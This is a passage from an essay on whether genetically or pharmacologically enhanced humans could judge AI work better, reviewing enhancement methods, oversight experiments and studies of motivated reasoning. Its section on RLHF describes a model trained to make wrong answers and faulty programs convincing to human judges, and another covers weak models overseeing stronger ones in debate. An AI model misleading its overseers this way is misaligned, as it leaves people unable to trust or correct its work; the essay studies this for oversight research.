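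The 5% column may be more realistic, because part of a score's success in a large population comes from differences between families. Parents who carry variants associated with high test scores may also provide more books and better schools, which would benefit all their embryos equally. A score that predicts 10% of the variation between strangers can therefore predict much less of the variation between siblings. All these figures are calculations, since no child chosen by such a score has yet grown up and taken an adult IQ test.

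### Germline editing

Germline engineering changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so every cell in the child carries the change. In his 2024 overview, Benson-Tilsen calls it "the way that will work". It could go further than embryo selection because it isn't limited to the gene combinations that two parents happen to produce.

The best of ten embryos from the same couple has a polygenic score about 1.1 population standard deviations above the average for that couple's embryos. Benson-Tilsen's simulations suggest that engineering could raise the score by 10 standard deviations. In 2024, polygenic scores explained more than 12% of the variation in IQ, which is a correlation of about 0.35. He rounds this down to a third, so a gain of 10 standard deviations in score would correspond to a gain of about 3.3 standard deviations in IQ, or 50 points.

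One way to enhance people genetically is to edit many variants directly. Another is to grow eggs or sperm from stem cells, pick the best, combine them and repeat, which allows several generations of selection in the laboratory. A third is to assemble a cell from the best available chromosomes. In each case, the finished cell also needs the epigenetic marks that natural eggs and sperm carry. These chemical tags control which genes are active, and an embryo needs them to develop. Benson-Tilsen described producing them in engineered cells as unsolved, and as the main bottleneck.

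The 50-point figure is a long extrapolation, because researchers measured the variants' effects in people with ordinary mixtures of them, and nobody has seen what happens when nearly all the favourable ones occur together. Direct editing could also target the wrong variants, since a variant may predict IQ only because people usually inherit it with a neighbouring one that has the real effect. Editing the wrong variant achieves nothing, whereas choosing whole embryos or chromosomes includes the neighbour too. Adding 50 IQ points by editing would probably mean changing hundreds of variants, while He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, had tried to alter one gene.

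Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that it could add at most 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. But many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and the editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells without damaging their DNA.

### Brain emulation

If researchers could scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer, they could speed up the copy, duplicate it or test improvements on it. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so there is no gain to report. Benson-Tilsen notes that scientists understand something of the nerve-cell processes that take less than a second, but very little about those that take more than about five seconds, which learning and sustained thought depend on.

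He also considers emulation the method most likely to cause value drift, a lasting change in what a person cares about that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. The deep brain structures most involved in motivation contain more varied kinds of tissue than the outer layers, so they are harder to model. Developers would probably fill the gaps with whatever made the copy work. The copy might then solve problems brilliantly but lack the values that made the original person trustworthy. An incomplete emulation could also teach developers how to build the dangerous AI that the overseers were supposed to prevent.

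### How the timetables compare

In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a writer who appears to be Benson-Tilsen guesses that strong enhancement through reproductive technology might be technically possible within 5 or 10 years, given perhaps $200 million to $1 billion. If the money had arrived at the end of 2026, the first enhanced children would be born between about 2032 and 2037 and turn 20 between 2052 and 2057. The writer adds that regulation would hinder the work and that few parents would use the method at first.

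Another commenter expects it to take about 50 years, though he admits this is a wild guess. He thinks scientists would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before anyone attempted gains of even 20 or 30 points. His caution seems closer to how medical researchers approach experiments on children, although a small country with permissive laws might move faster.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects the relevant AI far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

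Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest forecast from their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

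The forecast moved so far on one estimate that it could move back. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and the forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their simpler projections, which extend recent trends, range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But even if the forecast were 25 years too early, the first strongly enhanced children would be no older than 20 when the AI arrived. Even a child from an embryo selected at the end of 2026, with an advantage of perhaps 5 points, wouldn't turn 20 until 2047.

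So without the long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares require, the only enhanced overseers available in time would be adults using pills or electrodes. The best overall gains from these methods are about a fifth of a standard deviation on simple tests.

### Why intelligent people are imperfect evidence about enhanced people

Strongly enhanced people don't exist, so most of the evidence about how they would judge AI work comes from comparing people who already differ in intelligence. These comparisons may overstate the effect of raising someone's intelligence, and that effect could depend on when they receive the enhancement. Suppose that people who score 15 points higher on an IQ test catch 10 more flaws in every 100, but that they catch 6 of those 10 because they usually spent longer in education. An adult who gained 15 points from an implant would then catch only 4 more. Someone enhanced before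 birth might catch more than that, because able children tend to stay in education longer.

A higher test score may also not mean higher general ability. The brain-stimulation trials suggest that training can improve the tasks people practise and little else. An overseer who had trained for the test would then look more enhanced than they were.

How well existing studies can predict the effects of enhancement depends on the person's starting IQ. About one person in 44 scores above 130, so researchers can find plenty of people to compare with someone raised from 100 to 130. Only about one in 2,300 scores above 150. Someone raised from 145 to 185 would be beyond the range that IQ tests can measure, and a trend observed among ordinary people might flatten or reverse below that level. In his overview, Benson-Tilsen has an even higher goal of many people seven standard deviations above the average,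 which would be an IQ of 205.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways in which cognitively enhanced people might differ from the intelligent people we know. Being cleverer than everyone around them might make them overconfident and less willing to accept correction. Others might find it harder to teach them values, or to notice when they were mistaken or lying. The people who chose enhancement might also be unusual to begin with. If many people disapproved of it, those who chose it anyway would tend to be more willing than most to ignore other people's reasons for caution, which is a poor trait in an overseer.

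A method can also change traits it wasn't meant to change. Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond attention*, gave 151 healthy adults methylphenidate, atomoxetine (another drug taken to improve concentration) or a placebo. Each person then rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results. Half the possible results paid £1, so anyone could earn more by lying. People on the placebo reported winning 61% of the time, which implies they lied on about 22% of rolls. Those on methylphenidate lied on an estimated 6%.

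Both drugs quickened people's reactions, but atomoxetine had no significant effect on lying, and faster reactions didn't explain methylphenidate's effect on it. Researchers therefore couldn't have predicted that effect by studying naturally quick people. The effect was also unintuitive. When Kappes and colleagues asked 575 Americans to guess the result, only about 12% expected a large fall in cheating. The finding comes from groups of about 50 people and only narrowly reached statistical significance, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, this side effect would make an overseer more trustworthy.

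Other side effects could make an overseer worse. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (2020) describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn a new number system but made them slower to use it automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. Benson-Tilsen gives a general reason to expect such drawbacks, which he calls Algernon's law. If evolution could easily have made people more intelligent and didn't, the change probably had a drawback. The drawback may no longer matter, as when a brain needs more food than our ancestors could find. But evolution favoured people who left descendants, so a side effect that made people leave fewer could be harmless in an overseer, and one that didn't could still be harmful.

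Trials such as Kappes and colleagues' assign the drug at random, so they can separate its effects from mere correlation. But they can only test existing enhancements, which barely raise ability. Large differences in ability are found only among unenhanced people. Any prediction about an overseer whose IQ had been raised by 40 points has to combine these two kinds of evidence, and neither includes anyone enhanced that much.

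## Testing whether more able overseers judge AI work more accurately

The most direct test would be to give people of different measured intelligence the same AI answers, some right and some wrong, and compare how well each person tells the right ones from the wrong ones. The experimenters would need an answer key and enough answers of each kind to measure this ability in each person. Researchers have run parts of this test, but mostly with judges who differ in training rather than measured intelligence, or with AI models as the judges.

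### Judging answers of known correctness

*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts judge the output of EduPanel, an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the output before the experts checked it. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct outputs. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was about 1.1 (*z*(0.44) − *z*(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28). Their threshold for objecting was 0.7 standard deviations above neutral, which means they leaned toward accepting the output.

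These experts could catch 70% of the errors by objecting more readily, without getting any better at the job, but they would then reject about 27% of the correct outputs. To catch 70% of the errors while still rejecting only 10% of the correct outputs, they would need a sensitivity of about 1.8. A test of enhanced overseers would have to show this kind of rise in sensitivity.

Even studies that use questions with known answers often don't compare more able judges with less able ones. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 undergraduates judged AI answers to competition-level mathematics problems, some with a justification and some without. The study was designed to test whether AI raters could stand in for people, so it admitted only students who had passed a placement test in mathematics and English. This suited its purpose but removed much of the variation in ability. Each student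 also judged only 16 answers, too few to measure any one person's sensitivity reliably.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did measure intelligence. They gave people reasoning problems and the option to consult an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong, which people did on more than half of the problems. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got about 46% of the problems right when working alone, 71% with accurate AI answers, and about 31% with faulty ones. Paying people for each correct answer and telling them how they had done improved their performance, but faulty AI answers still made it worse.

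People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed the faulty answers less, as did people with a greater need for cognition. This is the most direct evidence that intelligence helps, but it doesn't establish how. Someone who ignored the assistant would also resist its mistakes, but would lose the benefit of its correct answers. An able person could also solve many of these problems unaided and notice that the assistant disagreed, but an overseer can't do that when the task is beyond their own ability.

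### Experts and non-experts

Experts often notice faults that others would probably miss. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The examining committee, made up of experienced members and judges, found "cardinal errors" of legal logic in the models' rulings. The committee worried that the best ruling, by GPT-4.1, looked professional enough to fool inexperienced lawyers, but no inexperienced lawyers graded the rulings to test this. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.1, so any errors that remain in their legal work may be harder for experts to find too.

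A judge also has to know how much an error matters. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared human experts with AI models as graders of university-level proofs. One proof relied on a graph being connected, with a path between every pair of points, but didn't state that assumption. The human expert gave it half marks, while the AI graders failed to penalise the omission properly. In other cases an AI grader identified a fatal error and still gave generous credit for the rest of the proof. Being better at finding errors would not fix this kind of misgrading, which comes from failing to recognise that one false step can make a proof's conclusion worthless.

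Expert approval is not always evidence that an answer is right, either. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025), professionals scored AI answers to patent exam questions for clarity, coherence and quality of justification. For two of the models, those scores correlated slightly negatively with correctness (−0.07 and −0.16). The professionals weren't mistaken, since they had been asked to judge more than correctness. But a developer who trained a model on such scores would reward well-explained wrong answers about as much as well-explained right ones.

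These studies concern expertise, which is a poor proxy for intelligence. For example, a patent attorney has training that an equally intelligent physicist lacks. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) offers a hint about whether expertise or intelligence matters more. The researchers chose the questions on which an expert and an AI model disagreed most about the quality of a research report. They then showed the experts these disagreements, along with the model's reasoning when it was available. Experts deferred to the model more often when the topic was further from their own speciality.

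Deferring may have been reasonable, since people who know less about a topic can learn more from an explanation. All of these judges were experts in something, so the difference probably came more from specific knowledge than from general ability. An enhanced overseer who was new to a field might defer in the same way. Higher intelligence would still help if it let the overseer learn the field faster, but the comparison of specialities provides no evidence on that.

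### When experts disagree with each other

Measuring sensitivity gets much harder when experts can't agree on the right verdict. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. An individual expert agreed with an AI judge 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The AI judge also agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

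In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated analyses of lung cancer data by AI agents with and without extra instructions for the task. The difference between the two groups of agents was smaller than the typical disagreement between experts rating the same analysis. The ratings' intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was negative, which means that two ratings of the same analysis were no more alike than ratings of different analyses. The analyses may all have been about equally good, or the experts may have had different ideas of quality. In either case, a researcher couldn't use one expert's ratings to check the accuracy of another's.

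In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 trained writers and 131 other college-educated people compared passages by people and by AI, without being told which were which. This design can show that writers and ordinary readers have different tastes, but not that the writers are more accurate, because there is no independent fact about which passage is better.

Mathematics is different, because a proof is either valid or not. Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of AI-written proofs, marked their verdict as uncertain for fewer than 3% of proofs. That figure may leave out the hardest cases, because graders could decline proofs they found too complex or too far from their expertise. It also measures the graders' certainty rather than their accuracy. But it suggests that skilled graders at least have a clear idea of what makes a proof valid.

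Better overseers would be easier to recognise in areas like mathematics than in the areas where people most want them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI ratings of research ideas with scientists' own. When AI judges chose between two ideas directly, they matched the scientists' preference only 53–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If enhanced people had disagreed with the scientists that often, we couldn't tell whether their judgement was better or worse without funding the ideas and waiting for the results.

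### How the capability gap affects oversight

Researchers can use AI models to vary the ability of both the overseer and its opponent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set weaker models to oversee stronger ones and measured how often the oversight succeeded. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, which were invented for chess. Engels and colleagues then gave each model two more ratings for each task, one for its skill as an overseer and one for its skill as the opponent.

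If the overseer's rating on a task is *E*ᴳ and the opponent's is *E*ᴴ, the chance that the overseer succeeds is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

If both sides have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance, or odds of 10 to 1 in its favor, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance.

Engels and colleagues expected a model's rating on a task to go through three stages as its general ability increases. At first, the model can't do the task at all, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above some minimum ability, its rating rises in a straight line. Eventually it plays as well as possible, and more ability doesn't help. They saw all three stages in a simple counting game in which perfect play is possible.

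In one of their oversight tasks, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model, the judge, had to pick the right answer from the transcript without seeing any source text. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On a set of yes-or-no questions, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

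Suppose that a judge as capable as the debaters has a debate rating 200 points above theirs, and that each point of general ability the judge lacks takes half a point off that lead. A judge 100 points below the debaters in general ability would then be 150 points ahead in debate rating, and would be right 70% of the time. A judge 400 points below would have no lead and would be right half the time. Suppose also that judges further behind than that can only guess. Now give each judge another 100 points of general ability:

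| Judge's general ability | Right before the gain | Right after the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points below the debaters | 70% | 76% |
| 400 points below | 50% | 57% |
| 800 points below | 50% | 50% |

The judge 400 points behind gains slightly more accuracy than the one 100 points behind, but is still wrong 43% of the time. The judge 800 points behind gains none, and would need 400 more points before doing better than guessing. So a modest enhancement could help an overseer who is somewhat less able than the AI but do nothing for one who is far less able.

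The numbers in the example are illustrative, but the middle row is close to the paper's estimate of a 51.7% success rate for debate at a gap of 400 points. The estimate was below 52% at that gap in all of the paper's tasks, even if the overseer could work through a chain of intermediate models. The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the least and most capable models the researchers used were only 274 points apart.

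How long an enhancement stays useful depends on whether stronger AI models are also better at the task. In the debates they weren't, so an enhanced overseer would keep the advantage when a stronger model arrived. If extra ability helped the AI as much as the overseer, a new model that was 100 points more able would cancel a 100-point enhancement. This varied across the paper's other tasks, and in one of them extra ability helped the AI more than the overseer.

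These results are not a reliable forecast for people, because the judges were AI models from 2025 or earlier and nobody knows how many Elo points correspond to one IQ point. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect how pleasant people find a model's answers. Engels and colleagues didn't test AI systems that cooperate to mislead the overseer, whose work is harder to judge than debates in which both sides try to win.

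### When training makes wrong answers convincing

Judges can do worse than guess if a wrong answer comes with a convincing enough argument. This happened in an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using automatic stand-ins for the human ratings, and then asked people to judge the model's work from before and after training.

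In one task the model answered questions about a long text, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but people approved its work more often. They also accepted more of its wrong answers:

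| Task and training | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a rater trained for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, with a general-purpose rater | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

In the setup in the table's top row, people judged wrongly 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code had cut the texts so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases, and the automatic rater never saw the texts. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information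 is part of a realistic setup.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-purpose rater, a newer model and complete texts, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The rater's scores also rose, so there was no sign that the model was learning to fool the rater. The newer model didn't learn to fool the rater even with shortened texts, although its accuracy then stayed close to chance. Chandna and colleagues fixed only this setup and didn't repeat the tests on people. They accept that training a model to win human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how often this happens in practice.

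Despite the faults in the training, experienced readers and programmers did accept wrong answers that the model had learned to make convincing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare judges of different ability, so the experiment doesn't show whether cleverer people would have done better. The details suggest that the answer depends on the task. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,800 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Readers had three minutes, so they could check only part of the text, and more time might have helped them more than higher intelligence.

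The student programmers mostly relied on a few simple tests, and after training the model wrote faulty programs that passed all of them. The programs were also harder to read, so the students couldn't easily follow the logic. A more able programmer might have found an input that made the program fail, or understood the code well enough to see the fault. Ability seems more likely to help here than with the long texts, though practice at testing programs could help too.

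### Checking a proof and judging what it means

Software can take over some checking completely. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released its AI's results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) explains that the four papers came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An overseer doesn't need exceptional ability to trust such a proof, because the computer rejects it if any step fails.

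But someone still has to compare the computer-checked theorem with what the paper claims in ordinary language. Number 10 points out that a formally correct proof doesn't guarantee that the two match for every published claim. Then someone has to work out what the theorem means for the encryption people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) addressed that question for the encryption standards published by NIST, the US standards agency.

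Anthropic's main result was a faster way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematical problems behind those standards. The theorem describes how the attack's running time grows with *n*, the size of each building block in the encryption. If other features of the system stay fixed, the number of steps is roughly:

$$n^{c \log_2 n}$$

The theorem's general statement leaves the constant *c* open, so it is true whether *c* is 1 or 16. In the current standards *n* is 256, or 2⁸, so the number of steps is (2⁸)⁸ᶜ, or 2⁶⁴ᶜ. An attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps if *c* were 1, about 18 billion billion, which might be feasible one day, but 2¹⁰²⁴ steps if *c* were 16, which no computer could ever complete.

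The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore used AI models to help estimate how many operations the attack would actually need. It concluded that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. Known attacks need far fewer and are already impractical. The new attack's advantage also depends on increasing *n*, whereas the standards keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by adding building blocks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography.

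The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also wanted standards bodies to prepare alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they were less efficient.

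This advice depends on a forecast about research that nobody has done yet, so Lean can't check it. More intelligent cryptographers might estimate the resources the attack needs more accurately, or see sooner how to improve the attack. To find out whether more able people make better judgements of this kind, researchers would have to score them on many such forecasts, each of which may take years to prove right or wrong.

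## Testing whether intelligence reduces motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner wants. An overseer who wants an AI system to pass may accept thin evidence that it is safe but demand much more to believe it isn't. Psychologists use the term "myside bias" for this leniency towards one's own side. More intelligent people might be better at noticing when they do this, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, or better at inventing reasons for what they already want to believe. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly by asking people about politics.

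### The contingency-table experiment

The experiment that made the second idea famous is by Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which they drafted in 2013 and published in 2017. They first gave 1,111 American adults nine problems that measured numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Each person then saw the results of a made-up study and said what it showed. For some people the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. One version of the handgun results looked like this:

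| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People saw only the counts, without the last column. Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with the ban (75%) and 107 of the 128 cities without it (84%), so the cities with the ban did better. But the ban can seem to have made crime worse, because 223 is more than both 75 and 107. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the same numbers showed that the ban made crime worse.

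Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. When the study was about skin cream, more numerate people did better, and about 75% of the top tenth in numeracy got it right. When it was about handguns, only 57% of the top tenth did.

Numeracy still helped with the handgun problem when the right answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had solved seven of the nine numeracy problems with people who had solved three. When the data supported the ban, the more numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely than the less numerate ones to recognise this. When the data went against the ban, the more numerate conservatives had a 21-point advantage over the less numerate ones. But when the right answer was unwelcome, the advantage was only 11 points for liberals and 3 for conservatives, and either figure could be due to chance.

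As a result, the more numerate people were more polarised than the less numerate. Among the more numerate, those whose politics fit the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be much smaller.

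Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to when people stop thinking. Everyone starts with the easy, wrong answer, and those who like it accept it, however good they are with numbers. Those who don't like it look harder, and the numerate ones find the mistake. On this account, a more numerate overseer would find more flaws than a less numerate one in a rival's AI system, but about as many in a system they favoured. The more numerate overseer would therefore be more accurate on average but less impartial.

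*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which Kahan reported a similar pattern. Americans took a test of cognitive reflection and then judged how valid it was as a measure of open-mindedness. Some had been told that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that climate sceptics do. People rated the test as more valid when they had been told that their own side scored higher, and this tendency was strongest among those with the highest scores. An overseer has to make the same kind of judgement when deciding whether a safety test is valid after a system they favour has failed it.

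### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found motivated reasoning overall, but it was no worse among numerate people. In an email quoted in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that it was misleading to call this a failed replication, because their sample differed from his in size and in how widely numeracy and political views varied.

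In a guest post on the website of Kahan's research project, the psychologist Mark Brandt pointed out that Ballarini and Sloman had tested 66 students, about 1% of whom were conservative. A sample with so few conservatives can't show how numerate conservatives differ from other conservatives. Each student also solved several problems, whereas Kahan's participants each solved one.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed a replication to meet this objection, reported in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was representative enough of the American population. They published their analysis plan in advance. Each person saw the numbers from the original study, presented as the results of a policy on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability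 or taxation.

People answered correctly 9.3 percentage points more often when the right answer suited their political side. More numerate people also answered correctly more often, and the estimated effect of numeracy was nearly the same whether the right answer was welcome (0.111 on the paper's scale) or unwelcome (0.110). The interaction, which measures whether numeracy widens or narrows the political gap, was practically zero.

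The results for gun control alone leaned the opposite way from Kahan's. Among people with below-average numeracy, those for whom the right answer was welcome did 19 points better than those for whom it wasn't, compared with a gap of only 2 points among people with above-average numeracy. But only about a fifth of the sample saw that topic, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

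Stagnaro and colleagues list ten other independent attempts to reproduce Kahan's result. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results, including a study of 3,000 people by Persson and colleagues. Since so many studies failed to reproduce the result, including the largest and most careful ones, numeracy probably doesn't make people more partisan when they read data.

In Stagnaro and colleagues' study, the most numerate people were more accurate than the least numerate but favoured their own side just as much. An advocate of enhancement would want less bias as well as greater accuracy.

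### Bias or prior belief?

People can draw different conclusions from the same evidence even when they have no wish to reach a particular one. Suppose one reviewer is 80% sure an AI model is safe and another is only 20% sure. Both see the model fail a test that gives the right result two times in three, so a safe model is half as likely to fail as an unsafe one. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, both reviewers should halve their odds that the model is safe. The first goes from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%, and the second from 1:4 to 1:8, or 11%. They still disagree strongly, though neither has made a mistake.

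Tappin and colleagues argue that experiments like Kahan's are hard to interpret because liberals and conservatives differ both in their motives and in the facts they have heard about gun control. If able people rely more on what they already know, they could appear more partisan without engaging in more motivated reasoning.

Their own experiments compared people's beliefs with what Bayes' rule required. In the first, 501 Americans said how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. After each answer they saw the word "true" or "false", knowing that this signal was right two times in three, and later they judged the statements again. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection ended up closer to the right probabilities, and there was little sign that they favoured their own party more than lower scorers did. However, a clever person can find much more to dispute in a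 200-page safety report than in a one-word signal of known reliability.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave Kahan's problem to 1,000 Americans. Numeracy didn't increase the effect of political identity, but it helped people more when the data agreed with what they already believed about guns, or even about the skin cream, which has nothing to do with politics.

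The finding only weakly supports the explanation from prior beliefs. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, and their participants got 49.9% of the answers right, no better than guessing. More numerate people did worse when the right answer was that crime or rashes had decreased, which suggests that something besides numeracy and belief affected the answers. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs, in a better sample. People were right 6 percentage points more often when the answer fitted their beliefs and about 8 points more often when it fitted their politics, with each effect adjusted for the other. Numeracy didn't change either effect.

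The distinction between wanting a result and expecting it matters less for oversight than for psychology. Someone who asks an overseer what a safety test shows wants an answer based on the test. If the overseer misreads the table because she expected the system to pass, she misses the flaw just as she would if she had wanted it to pass. Relying on prior belief is more defensible when she judges whether the system is safe overall, because a long record of good behaviour is evidence of safety.

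### Myside bias and sensitivity

The contingency-table problem gives each person one chance to be right or wrong, so it can't separate how well someone judges claims from how readily they accept them. Hubeny and colleagues could separate the two because each of their participants judged 80 statements. They calculated two thresholds for each person, one for accepting statements that suited the person's views and one for accepting statements that didn't. The difference between the two is the person's myside bias.

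In Hubeny and colleagues' first study, which was about politics, cognitive reflection had a correlation of 0.30 with sensitivity to the truth and 0.11 with myside bias. In their second study, which was about COVID-19 vaccines, the correlations were 0.32 and −0.12, though the −0.12 could be due to chance. The correlation with bias was therefore weak in both studies and changed sign between them. With 274 people in the first study and 222 in the second, the researchers could have missed a small effect on bias in either direction, but probably not one as large as the effect on sensitivity.

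The bias was also large. For political headlines, people's thresholds for welcome and unwelcome statements differed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, while their average sensitivity was 0.52, so whose side a claim favoured affected their verdicts more than whether it was true. For vaccines, the thresholds differed by 0.90 on average, and average sensitivity was 1.21.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had reached a similar conclusion about intelligence itself in work published in 2007. They asked more than 1,400 university students to judge factual claims that some of them had reason to dislike, such as claims about the harm of smoking. Smokers and non-smokers gave different answers, as did other groups with something at stake, but the differences were about as large among students of high ability as among the rest.

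In another of their experiments, American students read about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles. Roughly three quarters wanted to ban it when it was a German car on American roads, but only about half thought Germany should ban it when it was an American car on German roads. The more able students were as biased as the others. The students' situation was similar to an overseer's, since they were judging the safety of their own side's product or a competitor's.

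The newest evidence is *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026). In its main study, 1,359 Germans judged 20 claims about climate and energy or about migration and security. The correct answer favored the left for half the claims and the right for the other half. People counted as biased if they did much better on one half than on the other. The strength of this bias was almost uncorrelated with education (0.01) and weakly correlated with political knowledge (0.15), so people who knew more about politics were, if anything, slightly more biased.

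Stolp and colleagues measured education, which is a poor substitute for intelligence. Their index is also a gap in accuracy, so someone who simply knew more of the facts that favour the left would appear biased. Hubeny and colleagues instead measured a gap in thresholds. Still, on both measures, people who know more or think more carefully aren't noticeably less partial.

### When better thinking does reduce bias

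*Susceptibility to poor arguments* (Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 1,325 Finns rated 50 bad arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, such as that nuclear power should not expand because splitting atoms is unnatural. On a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified), they rated bad arguments for their own side 2.63 on average and those for the other side 1.98.

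Marin and colleagues combined cognitive reflection, scientific reasoning, open-mindedness and distrust of intuition into one score. People with higher scores were less likely to accept bad arguments for their own side (a correlation of −0.39). The correlation for bad arguments from the other side was only −0.11, partly because nearly everyone rejected those. Higher scorers were therefore less biased, but still biased. People's opinions on the topic explained about 21% of the variation in how they rated arguments, and the quality of their thinking explained about 7% more.

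The instructions may partly explain why these results differ from Stanovich and West's. Marin and colleagues told people to be objective and showed everyone arguments from both sides. Stanovich and West gave no such hint because they wanted to see what people did naturally. More able people may be better at setting their opinions aside when reminded to, but no more likely to think of doing so themselves. If so, enhanced overseers would need clear instructions to be impartial, which an employer can easily give. But the Finnish sample was unusual because most participants already knew something about analysing arguments. The score also reflected habits of thought, not only ability.

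### Recognising whose side benefits

A person has to know which side a claim helps before they can favour that side, and intelligence may make that easier. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, 2024) analysed two surveys with 9,035 Americans in total. The surveys included a ten-word vocabulary test, a rough measure of intelligence, and asked how warmly people felt towards groups such as feminists and Christian fundamentalists.

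On a 100-point scale, liberals with below-average vocabulary scores in 2012 felt about 12 points colder towards the most conservative groups than towards the most liberal ones. Among liberals with above-average scores, the gap was about 38 points. In 2016, the gaps were 30 and 51 points. Higher-scoring conservatives were slightly more hostile towards liberal groups than lower-scoring conservatives in 2012, but not in 2016. In a separate dataset of 3,498 people, cognitive reflection was unrelated to hostility.

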